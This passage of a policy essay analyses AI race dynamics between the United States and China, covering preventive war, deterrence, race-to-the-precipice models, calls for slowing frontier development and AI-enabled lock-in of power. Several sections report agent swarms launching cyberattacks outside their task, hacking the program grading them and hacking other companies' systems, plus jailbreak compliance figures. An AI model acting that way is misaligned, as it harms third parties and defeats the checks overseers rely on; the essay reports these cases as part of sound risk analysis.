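Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not end the other side's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if it became evident that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. So the disbelief that helps keep the peace now could disappear when the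 expected shift in power is largest and fastest.

They also describe how a race could lead to a war that nobody planned:

- Military AI would leave less time to think in a crisis. A state that was losing ground might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent.
- Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so both sides might expect to win, as Russia wrongly did in 1904.
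- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so competition over AI could help turn a crisis over the island into a war.

Rendall and colleagues write that China does not seem, at least in public, to be racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. If he is right, the risk of a Chinese attack on American AI is low for now, but American talk of a race could raise that risk by persuading Beijing that it has to compete.

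Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, argues in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage et al., 2025) that what political leaders believe about AGI matters more for war than what AGI can do. A government might attack to prevent an advantage that was never technically possible. Mueller adds that the leading country could be the attacker, if it already had AGI and wanted to stop anyone else from getting it.

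Mueller also gives a reason for China not to attack. China might prefer to let the Americans build AGI first, learn from their work through espionage, and then put the technology to better use, and an attack would spoil that plan. But the plan works only if China can catch up. Export controls and defences against distillation are meant to make that harder, so the policies that widen the American lead also give China less to lose by attacking.

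Estimates of the danger of preventive attack vary widely. The RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, offers a framework of the variables that affect this danger, not a single forecast. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Burdette's work at the low end of expert opinion about preventive conflict.

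### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

In the first version of the worked example, no fall in the odds could justify a war that does more than 9 in damage, or nine-tenths of everything there is to win. A large nuclear war would surely do more damage than that. So the risk of war depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country whose rival had much better AI.

Fearon, whose 1995 paper explained the commitment problem, thinks nuclear weapons would probably still deter war. In a chapter of the same collection, he writes that AGI could end nuclear deterrence only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

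A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. Even with only 200 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 13%. The defender could also add decoys and keep its control systems off any network.

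Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Missiles can change course at random, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel very long distances.

Fearon also argues that economic size no longer decides whether a country can defend itself. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more may win. An AI lead wouldn't necessarily help a country win that kind of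 contest.

If Fearon is right, a rival has much less reason to attack the leader. The leader also has less reason to race, because falling behind would threaten its survival less.

Fearon accepts that smaller wars are possible. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground.

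He is also less confident about crises than about planned attacks. If each side feared that the other was about to strike, a small improvement in first-strike weapons could make both more likely to attack, as with the gunslingers. Countries might also protect their deterrents in dangerous ways, such as by using missiles that need no further contact after launch.

Rendall and colleagues object that a superintelligence might get past a limit even if people can't imagine how. They cite a comparison with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. I find Fearon's case convincing for a lead of several months, since new weapons still require factories, training and time, and the other side can use that time to respond. The case is weaker if an intelligence explosion has stretched the lead to the equivalent of decades.

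### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

If nuclear weapons rule out a large war, a worried government might turn to smaller attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any project that aims for sole control of superintelligence. They would start with spying and hacking, and bomb data centres if nothing else worked. Each country would know that its rivals could wreck such a project, so none would attempt one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

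Critics doubt that the threat would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. By contrast, a country in the Cold War would have had little trouble recognising a large nuclear attack.

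The two sides would also have unequal stakes. Mueller notes that a country that is losing the race might happily accept an exchange of sabotage in which the leader loses more. The leader therefore can't deter it merely by threatening to damage its AI in return. Small, deniable attacks are the hardest to deter, but they may do too little damage to stop a project.

The proposal works better as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping them calm. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a less provocative approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to concentrate on making its AI industry resilient and countering new military uses of AI, so that it can avoid disaster whoever gets to AGI first. Spare capacity and better repairs make an attack less useful without threatening anyone.

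### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period if governments could see roughly how it was going, for example from published tests and the amount of compute in use.

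Kreps also expects AGI itself to help prevent war. Governments could use it to simulate a blockade or sanctions and see how a rival might react. Even if rival governments each used their own system, similar forecasts could help them avoid misreading each other.

Her argument addresses Fearon's first cause of war, hidden information, but applies much less to the commitment problem. A rival that can see the leader's progress may also see that its own position is about to collapse. In the table above, both sides know everything, yet a fast shift in power still makes war worthwhile at a much higher level of destruction than a slow one does. Faster progress therefore seems safest when both countries move at about the same speed, and most dangerous when only one speeds up.

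A race that is both fast and transparent may also be difficult to arrange. Kreps acknowledges that an open country may lose out to a secretive one, so both have a reason to hide their work. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, worries that fierce competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

### What could a leader do to reassure its rivals?

A leader could try to solve the commitment problem directly, by showing that it would not use its advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Patell and Guest call this restraint. They examine how the United States might make it believable, and identify two difficulties. The power shift problem is that a promise made today has to hold in a future where the leader is far more powerful and other countries can do little to punish it for breaking the promise. The type shift problem is that the leader's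 intentions may change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

Most ordinary signals work poorly against these difficulties. Suppose that dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive government. It would spend 10 now to look peaceful and avoid an attack, just as a peaceful government would, so a rival can't use the spending to tell them apart. A promise works better if breaking it carries a penalty, but the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter the aggressive government.

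| Type of signal | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A cost that the leader pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Voters may not care about a broken promise to a rival, and foreign governments may be too weak to respond |
| A cost that the leader pays whatever it does | Paying for research on making AI follow its rules | An aggressive government would pay it too |
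| A cost that the leader recovers by keeping its word | Keeping many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them | The chips may be worth much less than world domination |
| A guarantee that removes the option to attack | AI systems that always refuse to help threaten another country's survival | Nobody can yet build or verify such systems reliably |

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest steps. The United States could keep talking to its rivals, write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and appoint officials who have been cautious about using force. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations, and more information about secret weapons developed with AI. But some of these steps could backfire. New rules for AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons were about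 to appear.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, and a mechanism that automatically disables some of the leading country's military or financial systems if it strikes first. They compare this mechanism to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. They admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

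Rendall and colleagues propose the simpler step of sharing AI safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits when its rival loses control of superintelligence, so sharing safety research is useful even if the rival doubts the motives behind it.

### Would rivals believe it?

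If Chinese leaders were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them, probably no measure available today would reassure them. Patell and Guest reach much the same conclusion, but they point out that real governments are far less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would last.

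With that much doubt, partial reassurance can make a large difference, even to a rival that doesn't trust the leader. Suppose that in the first version of the example, the declining state thinks there is a 60% chance that its odds will fall to 0.1 and a 40% chance that they will stay at 0.5. Starting a war is worthwhile for it if the losses from fighting are below about 1.7. If signals of restraint reduce the 60% to 20%, that threshold falls to about 0.2. Below 14%, war isn't worthwhile even if fighting causes no losses.

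American signals currently point mostly away from restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that his administration has said it wants global dominance in AI. Mueller warns that when a government's words and actions conflict, foreign governments tend to believe the actions, and that a reputation changes slowly. Other governments would find it hard to believe a promise of restraint from a government that was also racing as fast as it could.

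China would face the same problem if it led. Several of Patell and Guest's proposals rely on Congress or American voters, so Beijing would need other ways to limit itself, and Patell and Guest don't say what those might be. The best time for either country to make commitments is while its lead is still modest, because its rival can then still check what it is doing and respond if it breaks its word.

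## Does a lead make AI development safer?

If a country is well ahead in AI, its companies can test a new model for longer, fix any problems they find, or abandon a risky design, and still finish first. In a close race, these delays may let a less careful developer win.

In ChinaTalk's February 2025 interview *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (summarised in Spanish in Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*), Amodei argued that the United States should use export controls to keep a two-year lead over China and spend part of that time on safeguards. If the two countries were level at every stage, he said, nothing would stop either from pushing the technology forward. Anthropic has since added that governments in a close race might hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind.

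A lead makes AI safer in this way only if the leader gives up less by being cautious as the lead grows, and responds by being more cautious. A simple model can show when the first condition holds, but the second depends on what real companies and governments do.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, *c*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

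Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.5 and faces a reckless rival, which takes no precautions, with a capability of 0.2. The rival scores 0.2, so the leader wins as long as 0.5 − *s* is more than 0.2, which allows a safety level of just under 0.3. Against a reckless rival at 0.4, the limit would be just under 0.1. A bigger lead allows more safety here, but perhaps less than one would hope, since a safety level of 0.3 still leaves a 70% chance of disaster. To be completely safe against a reckless rival, the leader would need a lead of 1.

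However, rivals don't have to be reckless. In the model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a margin of Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team must choose a level at least Δ lower to overtake it, which gives the second team an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If Δ is larger than *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

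| Leader's margin | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the enmity between rivals improves safety exactly as much as doubling the lead. A government could therefore increase its safety margin by improving relations with its rival, without extending its lead.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when nobody knows in advance who will lead. The next table applies their formulas to teams with random capabilities between 0 and 1.

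| Teams and enmity | Disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | If each team knows only its own | If all teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all these cases, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the runner-up tends to be closer. The average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

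More surprisingly, teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about who is ahead, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Visible progress therefore makes accidents more likely in this model, although Kreps hoped it would make war less likely. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, so Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend it.

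The risk also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, cutting safety makes less difference to who wins. For two fully informed teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 30%.

### What happens when the second team finishes?

The race in this model ends with the first powerful AI. In reality the second team may finish a few months later, and its AI could go wrong too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the first AGI might be safe and a later, more powerful system might not be. (They are also two of the three authors of the paper by Rendall and colleagues on war.)

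In a hypothetical case where two countries each build an AI with an independent 50% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 75%. If the leader uses its margin to cut its risk to 10%, that chance falls only to 55%. If the follower also cuts its risk to 10%, it falls to 19%. So most of the benefit depends on the follower also becoming careful, or on the leader using its safe AI to protect the world from an unsafe one.

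Anthropic thinks a large lead would also help make the follower's AI development safer, because the United States could engage with China about safety from a stronger position. That is possible, but a follower that is far behind might also feel it has no time for testing.

The model also leaves out any reward for winning by a larger margin, so its leader uses the whole lead to work on safety. A real company can use that time to win customers instead, and a real government may want a military advantage.

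### Whose margin is it?

In the model, a team's distance from the next team limits how cautious it can be, whichever country the next team is in. This complicates claims about national leads, because a team's closest competitor may be in the same country. Alberto observes in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier.

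Suppose the two leading American companies have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.49, the best Chinese company has 0.2, and enmity is 1. The United States is 0.3 ahead of China, but its leading company can maintain a safety level of only 0.01 without falling behind its American rival. If the two American companies agreed not to race each other, they could raise that level to 0.3. A national lead gives a country time to be careful only if its own companies stop racing one another, either by agreement or because the government makes them.

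### The call for a slower pace

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for roughly this. The essay shares its slogan with an open letter in which employees of AI companies had called for ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down:

- Since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.
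- A swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program that was grading it. One of the targets was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The attacks did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the whole internet.

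Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The middle step is the one that would turn an American lead into time for safety work. It is also legally difficult, because agreements between competitors to hold back can break antitrust law, and Amodei wanted a waiver, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

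He explained why companies should slow down now rather than earlier. He thought researchers could have done little with the pause people proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, researchers could learn a great deal from the models. On this view, a lead is most valuable if the leader keeps it until AI is nearly dangerous and then uses it to slow down.

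Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But the United States is about seven months ahead, so it couldn't get even one extra year by pausing unless China slowed down as well.

### How Washington responded

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, but President Trump did not. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". Both men accepted that AI might need some guardrails. Trump also thought that winning would itself help address the risks, according to the Associated Press's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*.

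Trump and Johnson both said America was ahead and gave that lead as a reason not to slow down, which is a bad sign for the safety-margin argument. Neither said how large a lead would have to be to allow a slowdown. In 2025 Amodei had worried that people would say "if we slow down, China will simply overtake us" when the two countries were level, but people also say it when America is ahead.

Trump's slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", implies an enmity close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where 1 means that a team considers a rival's win as bad as an AI disaster. If Chinese leaders come to believe the slogan too, a lead of any given size improves safety less.

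David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that they needed permission. He added that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he also suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. His suspicions are reasonable, since Anthropic was preparing to go public, but they don't settle whether Amodei is right about the danger. Sacks' advice also doesn't address the problem in the example above, that a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors.

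On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives announced a one-page accord on "super intelligence". It sets out four layers of control: companies should monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The outside auditor resembles Amodei's first step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits how fast companies may advance, and nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

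### What did Anthropic give up?

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over all the work of improving itself. One idea was a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

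Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying its next model by six weeks, to January, and moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also covers the delay.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is about a fifth of the American lead over China, and a single wait of 60 to 90 days would be roughly 30 to 40% of that lead. If American companies waited that long at each of three large steps and China did not slow down, they would lose most or all of their lead.

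Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that a leading developer will spend time on safety. It is weaker evidence about national leads, because the competitor most likely to benefit from it is OpenAI, which is also American. One delay by one company, two months after its chief executive warned of a possible catastrophe, also counts for little against the US government's refusal to slow down.

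### Would slowing down lose the lead?

Johnson's objection depends on China keeping the same pace if America slowed down. But a follower has less to copy when the leader slows down, and Chinese companies would also get less of the help beyond distillation that ChinaTalk's December analysis describes. They adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and they buy training material for much less a few months after it comes out.

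The effect of a slowdown depends on what kind it is. If American companies held finished models back for an extra six months of testing, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might not change much. But such a delay protects only the public, because the company would still have the model and its own capabilities would keep growing. According to The New Indian Express, the OpenAI swarm attacked its targets during a training run, so holding back the release would not have prevented the attack.

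Limits on compute, or on the use of AI to do AI research, would address the danger inside the companies. ChinaTalk expects such limits to reduce America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The Institute for Progress estimates that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. At that rate, American companies could give up half of their compute, fall back by about three months and still be ahead, though they would have less room for a second mistake.

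Amodei wants to combine this with a crackdown on distillation, which creates a difficulty. If Chinese companies could no longer follow and copy American ones, their lag might grow to 13 or 14 months, but their speed would depend less on America's. An American delay would then slow them less, so each month of delay would be more likely to shorten the lead by a full month.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. The New Indian Express is more doubtful about Amodei's wish to slow down and widen the lead at the same time. It describes a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. In one of the model's four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Greater fear of a catastrophe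 stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its chip supply does not. If this is right, a leader that wants to pause safely should put more effort into showing its rival evidence of the danger. The first of Amodei's essays has three paragraphs on chips but only one sentence on sharing incident reports with Beijing.

The early reaction from China fits this criticism. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". A proposal paired with tighter export controls is easy to read that way, even if its author is sincere about the risks.

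### Are American laboratories more careful?

A lead for the more careful country might make AI safer even if that country never slows down. Anthropic argues that American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, and the figures it gives are striking:

- In 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published the results of any safety evaluation. None had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers.
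- CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, which is a way to get round a model's refusals. American models complied with 8%.
- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests about weapons of mass destruction than American frontier models did.

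Anthropic competes with these companies and wants stricter export controls on China, so it has an interest in the comparison. CAISI may have one too, since it is part of the American government. Still, a gap between 94% and 8% is too large for a slight bias to explain. A more serious problem is that the first two figures are from 2025, and DeepSeek has released newer models since. The Kimi assessment suggests that the difference lasted into 2026, though it concerns another company.

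The figures also measure different things. A laboratory may test its models and publish nothing. Refusing malicious requests protects against misuse by people, but it is weak evidence of whether a model would stay under its developers' control, since a perfectly obedient model would do badly on CAISI's test.

American companies have a mixed record on loss of control. The swarm that alarmed Amodei belonged to an American company, and Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed agents hacking into other companies' systems. Better published safety practices therefore haven't prevented the kind of failure that matters most here. These incidents don't show that Chinese laboratories are safer, because American companies have more capable agents and may be more willing to disclose such failures.

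Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can strip out the safeguards, so even a careful developer loses control over how people use the model. American companies that keep their weights private can still fix a fault or cut off a user.

The contrast might partly reflect the lead itself. American companies often hold their best models back for months, while ChinaTalk reports evidence that Chinese laboratories rush theirs out. This fits the safety-margin argument, because companies that are behind have less time to spare. A wider American lead could therefore make Chinese laboratories hurry more. Money, national rules and company habits could also explain the contrast, and these few figures aren't enough to separate the causes.

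### Does trying to lead create the danger?

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that leads in AI don't last, and that deregulation doesn't reliably speed up innovation and leaves every country less secure. When each government drops its rules to get ahead of the others, they all face the same dangers.

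His evidence on the first point is that the gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. But systems this close in percentage terms can be far apart on hard tasks, and Chinese systems have stayed at least four months behind since 2023. The argument is partly right, though, because even if America stays seven months ahead for years, each capability will still reach China about seven months after it appears in America. If a capability is dangerous in careless hands, the lead only delays the danger.

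Abiri's second point challenges the safety-margin argument as well as deregulation. If good rules barely slow developers down, a country doesn't need a lead to adopt them. However, much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and putting a filter on a factory chimney is quite different from waiting three months before training. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that at least some precautions do slow developers down.

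Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, for the sake of argument, that AGI is coming soon and would let its owner dominate the world, but they still conclude that racing to build it is a mistake. One reason is that a faster race gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

The case for racing ahead in order to be careful later depends on the rival not speeding up in response. Suppose dangerous AI is five steps away and each step normally takes six months, so two level countries would both reach it after 30 months. If one doubles its speed, it gets there after 15 months and can then pause for 15 more before the other catches up. The total time for safety research is the same as before, and more of it comes at the end, when Amodei thinks it is most useful. But if the rival also doubles its speed, both get there after 15 months, neither has a lead,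 and the time for safety research is halved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

A country can also gain a lead by slowing its rival, as with export controls. This doesn't shorten anyone's time for research, but it may increase enmity, which could cancel any safety gained from the larger lead.

Amodei sees a version of the same problem between companies. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a company with good safety practices attracts staff and customers, so its rivals have to copy it. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

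Some of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other arguments concern what a leader would need besides time:

- Testing is useful only if a developer can stop when the results are bad. They call this ability capability restraint, a term they take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and think that a race weakens it.
- Laws and public debate are slow, and AI can't speed them up much. A race also rewards secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold developers to account.
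- Security is poor. On a scale of five levels, they put AI companies at two or three. A state that stole a model's weights could wipe out most of the leader's margin overnight.

These are arguments against racing more than against being ahead. A country with a secure lead might show more restraint in developing AI capabilities than one in a close race. But it would have to use part of its lead to improve security, and it would have to stop development when test results warranted it, which the US government has so far declined to require.

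### A danger that both sides share

Loss of control over AI differs from most dangers in international competition because it would harm both sides. If an American AI took over the internet, China would suffer too, and an American government would have no reason to welcome a disaster in a Chinese laboratory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small table of payoffs to ask whether this shared danger is enough to change what governments do. The numbers are one country's payoffs, and only their order matters.

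| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This country races | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better here by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the 2 is too high, given the dangers of a race, and reduce it to 1.

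That change makes the race look worse but gives neither country a reason to leave it, because 1 is still more than 0. A country whose rival is determined to race would do better to hold back only if both countries racing were worse for it than losing, as it would be if the bottom-right number were −1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow for this in a footnote, suggesting that human extinction may be worse than a rival's dominance.

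The payoff of 4 for racing alone may also be too high, because a country can lose control of its AI even if its rival holds back. If that risk brought the 4 below 3, each country would want to hold back as long as the other did, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. Governments that believe the risk is small will accept the first table and see a lead as something to protect. If they came to believe the risk was large, they would have a selfish reason to use the lead for safety work and to help their rival avoid losing control too.

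## Could a lead lock in one country's values or one group's power?

If developers learn to make advanced AI do exactly what its owners intend, they will remove much of the danger of losing control over it. But they will also give the owners a new kind of power, which might let them lock in their rule or their values permanently, as many rulers have wanted to do but none has managed.

### Why past regimes ended

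Some rulers died, and their successors reversed their policies. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, and the next year her half-sister Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Others depended on people who refused to obey. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops would not storm the building where their opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

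Rival states have also overthrown rulers. Pol Pot was still purging Cambodia's ruling party when Vietnam invaded in 1978, and he lost power within weeks. Beliefs also change without an attack. By the 1980s, many Soviet officials no longer believed the doctrine they enforced.

### How AI could remove these limits

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could change this. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, retells their argument. It imagines a power that dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. That power would:

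1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to do so, for example by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI when its meaning is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places.
4. Restart the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goal after years of learning.

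Storing the copies is the easiest part to believe. Suppose there are ten copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in any year, and engineers repair the damaged ones annually. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in a hundred billion billion. No church or royal family could preserve its founder's wishes that reliably. But an enemy could destroy all ten copies on purpose, so the AGI would also need protection.

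Other parts of the argument are less secure, and some of them aren't technical at all.

| What ended past regimes | How AI might prevent it | Technical claim | Political guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers died | An AI carries on a ruler's goals, or medicine greatly extends the ruler's life | AI can keep a complex goal unchanged | Colleagues and heirs accept this instead of taking over |
| Subordinates refused | Machines do the work of soldiers, police and officials | The machines obey reliably and resist hacking | A government replaces most of these people, and they let it |
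| Rivals intervened | The leader disarms its rivals, or defends itself so well that nobody can attack | A lead in AI can produce such an advantage | The leader wants to use it, and rivals don't strike first |
| Beliefs drifted | Rulers choose the values of new AI systems and check them against the original | Developers can read and set an AI's values precisely | Rulers never change their own minds |

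Several of the technical claims are in effect predictions that someone will solve alignment. Nobody can yet align AI reliably, so this kind of lock-in isn't possible today. But the research that would prevent a loss of control would also make this lock-in possible. If alignment fails, the AI's own values may be the ones that last.

Finnveden and his co-authors mainly consider what would be possible. MacAskill goes further and thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to shape the very long-term future. His main reason is that people with power have usually tried to keep it, and he expects them to go on trying when they have better tools.

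A government might not need permanent control at the start. If it could secure ten years in power, it might use them to secure another 20, and then another 40, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". It is much more likely to keep power if the risk of losing it falls at each stage. With a constant 10% risk per stage, the chance of surviving ten stages (about 10,000 years) is 35%, and it falls towards zero with further stages. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance never drops below about 81%.

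### The leading state dominates the world

A national lead causes lock-in most directly if the leading state becomes too strong for any other country to resist. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all others, even if its lead is small when the explosion begins.

If each country's AI capability, measured in some useful unit, doubled every 12 months, a country with a seven-month lead would have about 1.5 times its rival's capability. If AI research done by AI shortened the doubling time to one month, the same lead would give it 128 times its rival's capability.

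In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts that either country will get a lead large enough for such a lock-in. He points out that Chinese laboratories trail American ones by only months, that America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, and that even many optimistic researchers have become sceptical of a sudden takeoff. The last reason has become weaker since June, because according to Amodei, AI was speeding up its own development by September. The closeness of the race is a better reason for doubt, but as the arithmetic shows, a lead of a few months can still produce a huge gap if progress becomes fast enough.

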